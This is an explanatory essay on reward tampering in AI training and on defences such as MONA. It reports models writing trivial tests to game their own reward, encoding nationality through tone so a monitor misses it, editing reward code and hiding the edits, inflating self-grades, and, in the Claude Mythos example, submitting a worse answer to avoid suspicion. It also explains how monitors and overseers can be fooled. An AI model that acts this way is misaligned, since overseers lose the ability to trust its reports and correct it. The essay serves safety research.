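In one task, the model read a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program and earned reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. A fixed copy of Gemini graded the tests, but only on whether each was valid and correct, so ten trivial tests could get full marks.

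The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose a model's program would pass 70% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set. Over both steps, the model would earn 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 with the thorough set and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with the trivial set, so two-step training favors trivial tests. In one-step training, the model would earn 0.1 with either set, so there is no incentive to write the trivial one.

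The researchers ran each kind of training with ten random seeds. The two-step models reached a high measured reward, but their programs did badly on thorough held-out tests. The one-step models had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

After about 500 training updates, a two-step model that had to sort a list of numbers wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The scoring also subtracted 0.002 for every character of code, so leaving out the sorting command raised the score by 0.016. Later in training, the two-step models' programs returned a constant.

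The tests measure the program, so this is close to sensor tampering, although the designers had asked the model to write the tests. Nobody checked afterwards whether the tests were thorough, so the model had no penalty to foresee, as in the camera worlds.

The setup was also somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. The researchers believe this affected what the model tried during training. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to hack, so both kinds of training produced honest models.

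Another experiment gave no clear result. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected that training over the whole series would teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did when trained on one auction at a time. The researchers suspect problems with the learning setup.

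### A hidden signal in loan summaries

In the other two-step task, the model could earn more by using information it was supposed to ignore. The researchers generated loan applications and marked each for approval if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. They reversed 30% of these decisions at random, then made every approved applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Nationality therefore predicted the "correct" decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

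The model first summarized the application, then made its decision from the summary alone. Another language model, the monitor, read the summary and subtracted up to 1 point if it mentioned or hinted at nationality.

Over five runs of each kind, the one-step models scored about 0.4 and the two-step models scored higher. The monitor's average penalties were below 0.002 for both. The two-step models had learned to convey nationality through tone. When two applications differed only in nationality, the summaries gave the same figures, but the one for the English applicant expressed more doubt about them. Other negative summaries emphasized missing information, such as the applicant's credit history.

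To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. Reward would drop from 1 to −1 for a model that relied entirely on nationality and stay at 0.4 for one that ignored it. The two-step models' reward fell sharply, and the one-step models' hardly changed.

The monitor's penalty for openly mentioning nationality does not seem to explain why the model hid the signal. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The two-step model still left nationality out of its summaries and conveyed it through tone.

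Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which affected what it tried. With the sign reversed, mentioning nationality openly could have earned up to one extra point and would have made the decision easier. A planner like the one in Camera Dropbox would have mentioned it to earn the extra reward. The loan task therefore shows that training over two steps can produce a signal that a monitor misses, but it is weak evidence that the threat of a penalty leads to concealment.

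### Ratings given after the outcome

In both tasks, training that counted a later reward made the model less honest, because the model could influence that reward by being misleading. Counting later consequences might make the model more honest if those consequences expose what it did.

Chatbots often learn from ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, before they know whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with hindsight feedback, in which the evaluator learns what happened before rating the conversation. In the main task, a simulated customer chose among three products and had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

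The researchers also measured the purchase's true value to the customer. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $800 and the customer paid $1,000 for another suitable one, the purchase was worth 0.8.

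When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, a larger language model simulated the outcome of the purchase, and the evaluator saw that outcome before rating the chatbot. In one example, the chatbot trained this way correctly told the customer that none of the products had 8K resolution.

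The chatbot can raise an immediate rating by exaggerating, because the rating depends partly on what the customer expects. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys and what the product is really like, so exaggerating doesn't help if it leads to a bad purchase.

Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots trained in each way with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
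|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A model misled people less when its reward included the consequences of misleading them, which is fairly good evidence for a version of the deterrence argument. But the researchers changed what the evaluator knew and didn't vary how far ahead the chatbot planned. The chatbot also had no way to interfere with the simulation that told buyers whether the product met their requirement. A robot that taped over its sensor and also fooled the later inspection would still get a good hindsight rating.

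Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight feedback can reward multi-step hacks. A false claim about a television takes only one step, and the outcome exposes it. With a longer strategy, a good rating for the outcome reinforces every step that led to it, including steps the evaluator doesn't understand. When Farquhar and colleagues rated loan summaries by the decisions that a separate, fixed model made from them, the hidden signal reappeared. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need to change for decisions with many stages.

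### Editing the reward and grading oneself

In an early experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a language model would go from small forms of cheating to changing its own reward. The training tasks began with flattering a user's political views and progressed to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, without having trained it to edit that code.

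The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the tampering. A model that was not trained on the earlier tasks never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter people made tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers tested 2024 models in an unusually favorable setting, where they told the model that it was in training and gave it a private place to write out its plans. They varied its earlier experience of cheating, not its foresight, so the rates don't show how foresight affected tampering. But the seven cover-ups show that a model can learn to hide reward function tampering without any training on that task.

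A model that grades its own work can tamper more easily. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Llama-3.1-8B gave its summaries high grades when those grades determined its reward. The researchers also trained models that graded themselves but were rewarded based on an outside measure of accuracy. In the summarizing task, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Overconfidence could therefore account for more than half of the inflation, and the incentive for the rest.

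The effect also depended on the task. When models had to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, the grades that counted as reward exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Another model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so models that tampered didn't always stop doing the task.

The researchers warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether people deploy it. That would take foresight, because the model would benefit only after people acted on the grades.

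### Whether models do what the grader rewards

Models that flatter or inflate grades may have learned a habit without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking more directly by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. If the model then behaves differently, its beliefs about the grader are affecting its behavior.

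They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Without the contrasting claim about the leaders, a model might treat what the grader rewarded as what its developers wanted.

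Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The researchers recorded how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This difference was also much larger for the late version in another task, where the model could falsify a report.

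The researchers ran a similar test with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, though the increase was clear in some tasks and uncertain in others. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, including that later versions of the models might remember the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the results.

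Training that specifically rewarded hacking had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted one style choice by 33 percentage points on average before this training and by 86 points after. In Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

These results are evidence against the view that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make a model seek reward. As training continued, o3 behaved more like a sensor-scored agent, at least in these tasks. But a model can do what a grader rewards without tampering with the grader, and the experiment didn't measure how far ahead the model planned.

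### Longer tasks and more reinforcement learning

Several benchmarks have measured how cheating changes as tasks get longer or models get more training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, in chains of up to seven tasks. The exploits included tampering with evaluation code, but also reading leaked answers and skipping required work. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off.

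The jump at five tasks probably has little to do with planning further ahead. Models could check their own results in the first four tasks, but the fifth was graded on criteria they couldn't see. Thaman also ran only five chains of each length per model.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build programs ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. The researchers subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

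One agent in this benchmark produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tries to build a kernel and fails to make its parts work together also shows a large gap, so much of the increase may reflect the difficulty of large programs. Giving the agents more rounds of revision didn't close the gap, and in some settings it made the worst cases worse.

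Tampering can take many steps. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of software tasks that take agents several hours, some attempts to exploit the grading took 30 to 40 steps or more. In 15 of the 20 tasks, at least one agent attempted an exploit, but none earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same task.

In one of Thaman's tasks, an honest solution took about eight commands, while o3 copied the answers from a leftover file in two. Even a short-sighted agent would have reason to take a shortcut like that. In Camera Dropbox, by contrast, tampering took longer than delivering one box. Longer tasks can add steps to the honest solution without adding any to the shortcut, so cheating could increase even if the model's foresight doesn't.

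Experiments that vary task difficulty support this explanation. Thaman made the honest solutions harder without adding new ways to cheat, so that successful honest solutions typically took 23 commands instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that most models cheated more as games got harder. It made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the game, so a longer task can't explain the extra cheating there.

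Models trained with more reinforcement learning often cheat more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning afterwards. Thaman found exploits in 0.6% of V3's runs and 13.9% of R1-Zero's. The rest of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

More capable models don't always cheat more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits in Thaman's standard tasks, and stronger models had smaller gaps in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests coding agents, found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but its results don't rule out that the models had only shifted their hacking to harder tasks.

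All these comparisons change general ability along with foresight. A model with more training may plan further ahead, but it may also be better at honest work, at finding files, and at guessing what a grader checks. Being better at honest work makes tampering less necessary, while the other two skills make it more attractive. To isolate foresight, researchers would need to hold the model and task fixed and vary only how many later steps count, as Farquhar and colleagues did for one and two steps.

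### Whether models care about anything after the task

A model may plan hundreds of steps within a task without having any goal that extends beyond it. Redwood Research distinguishes several goals that training could produce. A model might seek the best return for its current action, the highest reward for the current episode, or continued influence over how the AI behaves after training. Only a model with the last goal would accept a low score today to avoid being replaced next month.

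Training may not favor one of these goals over another. Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end of an episode, so the action with the best return also earns the highest reward for the episode. A model whose goal is lasting influence will usually seek high reward too, since training reinforces behavior that earns reward.

The results on o3 don't show how far into the future its goals extend. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want the grader's approval as an end in itself, or so that nobody changes it later. Either kind of model would break the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

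Other evidence weakly suggests that many models don't consider what happens after the task. In Ozer and Nti's experiments, the prospect of a human review didn't significantly reduce cheating. Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. A model worried about a later review would have reason to be more discreet. However, a model that was good at hiding its exploits might not appear in these figures.

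In some cases, a model did consider being caught. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes how the model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up part of its score to make detection less likely, as the concealment argument predicts. But a check could have affected its score on the same task, so this doesn't show that it cared about anything after that task.

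Redwood Research suggests what it calls honest tests, in which developers would give a model real control over its reward on an isolated computer and tell it truthfully what they were doing. A model that cared only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decided not to deploy it. A model that wanted to stay in use should leave the reward alone. However, the model might not believe the developers, and training it to pass such tests might just teach it to distrust them.

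Researchers could also adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They would train one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader's verdict determines whether developers retrain or replace the model, and another copy on documents saying that the verdict has no effect after the task. Both copies would receive the same reward within the task. If the first copy worked harder than the second to get a favorable verdict, that would be evidence that its goals extend beyond the task.

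## Shortening the horizon to prevent tampering

Concealed tampering is worthwhile only if the agent counts rewards many steps away. Designers could try to prevent it by shortening the agent's horizon, but that change alone would encourage crude tampering. In the three-plan example, an agent that counts rewards only one step ahead tampers crudely, and no later penalty can deter it. It would also skip useful preparation, such as fetching a mop.

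Farquhar and colleagues use an overseer's judgment to replace the foresight an agent loses when its horizon is shortened. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), trains the agent only on the immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be later.

### The training objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the return, which includes all later rewards. MONA adjusts the action at step t to increase

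rₜ + Aₜ,

where rₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ, the approval, is the overseer's forecast.

In the three-plan example, suppose the overseer gives an approval of 0 both to honest work and to the first step of preparing concealed tampering. Honest work scores 0.5 and the preparation scores 0, so the agent works honestly. The overseer doesn't need to know what the preparation is for, as long as they don't rate it more than 0.5 above honest work. Crude tampering scores 1 before approval, so the agent avoids it only if the overseer recognizes it and rates it more than 0.5 below honest work.

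In Camera Dropbox, the approval for each move was the reward the agent would still collect if it then followed a policy of delivering one box. Suppose the agent is 6 moves from delivering a box. A move toward delivery leaves 5, so its approval is 0.95, and it scores 0.94 after the 0.01 penalty for moving. A move toward blocking the camera might leave 7, for a score of 0.92, so MONA gives the move toward delivery a higher score. Ordinary training values the blocking move at 1.83 if it starts a 17-step plan that delivers both boxes.

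Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version between the two, which counts the rewards of M steps and then adds one approval:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + A

Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and setting M to the length of the whole episode gives ordinary training. The cutoff is stricter than a low discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives 50 steps later still adds about 5 to the value of the current action, but with M = 10 it adds nothing.

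Rewards beyond the cutoff can still indirectly affect the agent's actions when M is greater than 1. With M = 10, the action at step 5 depends on rewards up to about step 15, and the value of the action at step 1 depends on what the agent will do at step 5. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict but probably less dangerous than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

### Which future states the agent has a reason to control

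An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained in the ordinary way has such an incentive over every later state and reward. An agent trained with MONA has one only over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each action to the state it produces, from each state to the next, and from each state to its reward. The agent has a control incentive over anything that lies on a path of arrows from its action to a quantity it is maximizing. In ordinary training, there is a path to every later reward:

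action → state → next state → … → later state → later reward

That path passes through every intermediate state, including one in which a box blocks the camera. Under MONA, later rewards still exist, but the agent chooses its present action to increase only the immediate reward and the approval. No arrow leads from the later rewards to either of these, so only the paths that end at the immediate reward or the approval matter.

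A robot trained this way has no incentive to loosen its sensor today to make tampering easier tomorrow. But its actions still affect its reward through the overseer's approval, so it has an incentive to make the overseer think highly of what it is doing now.

Two further results show that the policy MONA produces depends on the source of the approval. If the approval equals the value of the best possible continuation, MONA produces a policy that is optimal by the observed reward. When the agent can fool its sensor, that policy includes tampering, so approval based on perfect foresight about the observed reward would bring the tampering back. If the approval instead equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it can always copy the expert's next step and departs from it only when another step looks better.

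### Neural networks in Camera Dropbox

The experiments that varied search depth in Camera Dropbox calculated the agent's behavior exactly. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks there with PPO, running both ordinary training and MONA ten times. Heath took the final rates from the data they released:

| Behavior | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and delivers two boxes | 91.5% | 0% |
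| Delivers one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Delivers no box | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA could have prevented tampering in two ways. The approval might have led the networks to the one-box solution so quickly that they hardly ever tried blocking the camera. Or they might have tried it and found that it brought no benefit. The second explanation is more reassuring, because a capable agent will probably think of tampering eventually.

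To separate the two, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that always tampered. The network unlearned the tampering and learned to deliver one box, in about as many steps as a network that started from scratch. They plotted only the best of three runs but say the others looked similar. In a post about the method, they report a similar result for the task in which a language model wrote its own tests. MONA taught the model to write good tests even when its training included episodes with trivial ones.

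The approval, by contrast, is meant to make the agent competent. In the exact calculations, the agent without approval had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

### Learning the approval from data

The researchers trained the neural networks with perfect approval, which they computed from a policy that already solved the task. A designer with such a policy could use it directly, so Heath tried approval that a program had to learn from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behavior, and another the probability that it was part of tampering. The approval was the first estimate minus the second, so an action with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 got an approval of 0.5.

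In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it delivered a single box only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath ran most versions only once.

This is weak evidence that learned approval prevents tampering, since an agent that usually can't deliver one box has little chance of delivering two. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behavior. With more training, the agent might start to tamper, or it might become competent without doing so.

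### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could let events play out and approve the actions that led to good results, instead of relying on a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task, where a model summarizes an application and then decides on it from the summary. They gave each summary to a copy of the model that didn't change during training, and used the reward for that copy's decision as approval for the summary.

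Training still counted only one step, and the summarizing model couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions. But it learned to convey the applicant's nationality through tone, because tone affected the fixed copy's decisions. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed.

The researchers also studied the models from ordinary two-step training by measuring how much less reward their summaries earned when a fixed decision-maker made the decision. Early in training, the difference was small, so the summaries seem to have influenced almost any reader. It later grew to about half the model's reward, as the model learned to read its own signals better than the fixed decision-maker could. The scheme needed only a persuasive summary at first and later came to need two coordinated steps.

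Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after it | The agent can't learn plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it is if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge it |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee high reward without revealing that it comes from tampering |
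| Finishes the task themselves and uses the resulting reward | The agent may steer them into completing a hack without noticing |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulation | Hacks that work in the simulation earn approval |
| Has the AI finish the task in the real world | This is the same as ordinary training |

In a prediction market on the loan task, for instance, traders might notice the hint about nationality in a summary and correctly bet that the model would earn a high reward. The overseer would see only the price and approve the summary.

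Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's usefulness without observing what follows will often be the best choice, and they used this method in their main experiments. The ordering is mostly conjecture, though the loan experiment supports one part of it. Heath leaves approval based on simulated outcomes to future work.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

MONA doesn't protect the approval signal. In REALab, a simulated world where an agent collects apples and movable blocks store its feedback, an agent trained on one-step ratings still picked up a block when it came close to one. A 2020 paper proposes decoupled approval as a remedy.

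At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for walking to an apple and 0 for grabbing a block, and that grabbing a block adds 5 to whatever rating is recorded. An agent that instead asked about the action it carried out would get 5 for grabbing the block and 1 for walking to the apple, so it would learn to grab the block.

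With decoupled approval, the recorded ratings are:

| Action the agent takes | Rating if it asks about the apple | Rating if it asks about the block |
|---|---|---|
| Walks to the apple | 1 | 0 |
| Grabs the block | 6 | 5 |

Asking about the apple returns a value 1 higher than asking about the block, whatever the agent does, so training favors walking to the apple. In REALab, agents trained this way learned to gather apples instead of tampering with the blocks.

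Decoupled approval works only if the corruption of the feedback depends on what the agent did and not on what it asked about. If grabbing a block raised only the ratings for grabbing blocks, the agent would learn to grab them. The supervisor also has to recognize tampering when asked about it. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method similar in spirit to MONA but say it needs stronger assumptions.

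### An agent confined to one episode

Another design lets the agent plan through a whole episode but isolates the episode from the rest of the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

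*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that maximizes only the reward of the current episode. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then all its rewards are final, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world. The paper contrasts it with the idealized agent AIXI, which would learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses and look for a way to control the key press.

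The agent also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds, which would fit all its experience as long as nobody had ever tampered with the memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favor models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a factor β below 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 10 more cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which outside events affect the reward must track the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

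If that assumption holds, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The agent also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. To support the assumption, the researchers note that successful agents on a public set of tasks used more memory in larger environments, but this evidence is only loosely related. Nobody could run the agent, because it considers every computable world.

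Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may do something even when a diagram shows it has no incentive to, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about where reward comes from. This also applies to MONA.

The sealed room does less than MONA to prevent deception during the episode. The agent could use a hundred messages to lead the operator to a wrong conclusion, and training would reward the whole sequence. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is correct. They argue that this isn't dangerous, since people can find the mistakes later and ask the agent to criticize its own proposals in another episode. They take blackmail more seriously, but point out that an operator who received a threat could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room.

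### Tampering within a single step

MONA does not remove the incentive for tampering that brings reward within one step. In the test-writing task, some models wrote programs that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer. Such programs pass even good tests, and the researchers discouraged them by penalizing long programs.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to oversee, because they give the agent fewer ways to mislead an evaluator, and designers can make them too small to do much damage. If a cleaning robot's step is one arm movement, then fetching tape, unrolling it and sticking it over the sensor are separate steps, and the overseer rates each one. If a step is a whole shift, the robot can tape the sensor, collect a shift's worth of reward and remove the tape before the overseer rates anything.

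In his interview with Filan, Lindner advised designers to use the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't reverse. For example, they might review a research agent's approach after an hour instead of judging its results after a day. Farquhar and colleagues say the safe step for an AI far more capable than people may have to be short, and perhaps nobody knows how short.

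The length of a step also determines whether MONA prevents concealment. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by emailing malicious code until a scanner detects it. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so the scanner misses it. They argue that MONA wouldn't, because compressed code doesn't look more useful to the overseer. That seems right if compressing and sending are separate steps. But if the agent does both in one step, and the scanner's penalty counts in that step, compression increases the agent's immediate score, so MONA would reinforce it.

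### Losing plans that people don't understand

The overseer can also fail to approve a good plan. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move, because its value surprised people.

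Filan thinks this example may be too pessimistic, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. Lindner said he often recognizes a good research proposal that he wouldn't have come up with, so an agent trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. The reward in Go is accurate, so the experiment would measure how much performance MONA loses when there is nothing to tamper with.

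An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the reward it observes than an agent trained to maximize that reward. The MONA agent did better work despite its lower score in the test-writing and loan tasks because the reward was faulty, but a lower score would mean worse work if the reward were accurate. Lindner also expects good approval to be expensive to collect.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time unless developers couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures and didn't trust their monitor to find them. They recommended improving monitoring first. Coding agents have since attempted long exploits in SWE-Marathon, though unsuccessfully, so the advice may need revisiting.

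### Misleading the overseer

MONA removes the reward for preparing to tamper, but it doesn't penalize the preparation. If the overseer rates trivial and thorough tests equally, training doesn't push the model toward either, so it keeps its existing habits. Filan pressed Lindner on this, since trivial tests are also the easiest to write. Lindner answered that the language model grading the tests probably favored varied ones slightly, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He thinks most human overseers would have a similar preference.

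The loan task has a related weakness. Summaries might unintentionally differ slightly by nationality, and MONA still rewards the model for using those differences in the second step. Lindner said that stronger training might produce this result even under MONA, though an accidental signal is much more likely when it has to carry only one piece of information.

Filan pointed out that an overseer is most vulnerable when they foresee that a step will lead to high reward but not that the reward will come from tampering. If they don't foresee the high reward, they won't give the step extra approval, and if they foresee the tampering, they will reject it. Suppose an agent proposes to set up a company and tell it to maximize profit. The overseer may correctly predict the profit but be unable to predict that the company will falsify its accounts.

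Lindner thinks this partial understanding is rare when a person thinks through a plan, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it. He describes the company example as a case in which the overseer approves the outcome in advance. Such cases may become more common as agents delegate work to other programs, because it is easier for people to check the instructions than to check everything the programs will do.

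### Models that plan anyway

*Arguments Against Myopic Training*, a 2020 essay by AI researcher Richard Ngo, makes a broader objection. Filan retells an example from it in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer imagines how the book will turn out. If the overseer pictures a bestseller and doesn't realize that it will be propaganda for AI, they approve the paragraph. Training then rewards the first step of a long deceptive plan, even though it scores only that step.

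Lindner accepts that a model following such a plan could get the highest possible score under MONA. He doubts that training would produce such a model, because the argument starts with one that already plans far ahead and wants to deceive people. A model without such a plan would have to come across its early steps by chance, and those steps would usually look odd to an overseer. This reply is convincing for a model that learns everything from MONA, but weaker for a language model, which may already have goals and be able to plan before MONA begins.

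Farquhar and colleagues consider the objection reasonable. They describe an agent that thinks about its goals while it works and chooses a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, but training might still favor agents that reason this way because they are good at other things.

MONA shortens the optimization horizon without changing how far ahead the agent can plan. An agent trained with MONA may be able to foresee an entire concealed tampering plan and still not carry it out, because no step of the plan has ever increased its reward. If the agent already aims for a high sensor reading next month for some other reason, MONA discourages the plan only if the overseer rates one of the plan's steps below honest work.
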